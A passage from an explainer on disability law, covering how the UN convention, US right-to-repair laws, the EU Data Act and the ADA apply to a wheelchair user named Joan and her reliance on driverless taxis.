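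The UN disability convention addresses supply more directly. Article 4 commits governments to promoting the availability of assistive technology, with priority for affordable kinds, and Article 20 commits them to helping people get good, affordable mobility aids. Neither article binds companies. The United States signed the convention in 2009 but never ratified it, so Joan can't rely on it.

American repair laws are more specific. A Colorado law in force since January 2023 requires makers of powered wheelchairs to supply owners and independent repairers with parts, software, tools and manuals on fair terms. Washington state passed a similar law in 2025. A federal exemption, last renewed in October 2024, lets people bypass software locks to repair medical devices, but it doesn't require the maker to help them. None of these laws helps owners get parts that are no longer made. Since September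 2025, the EU's Data Act has given users of connected devices a right to the data those devices generate, though generally not to what the company infers from it.

The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids private transport companies from discriminating against disabled passengers. Its rules don't require businesses to supply customers with personal devices such as wheelchairs, and the Act doesn't require a taxi company to stay in business or keep serving a particular city. If the company withdrew its driverless taxis from Phoenix, the commuter could drive to work the next morning, but Joan would have no way home from choir. The company would still be treating them alike, so its withdrawal would probably not count as discrimination.
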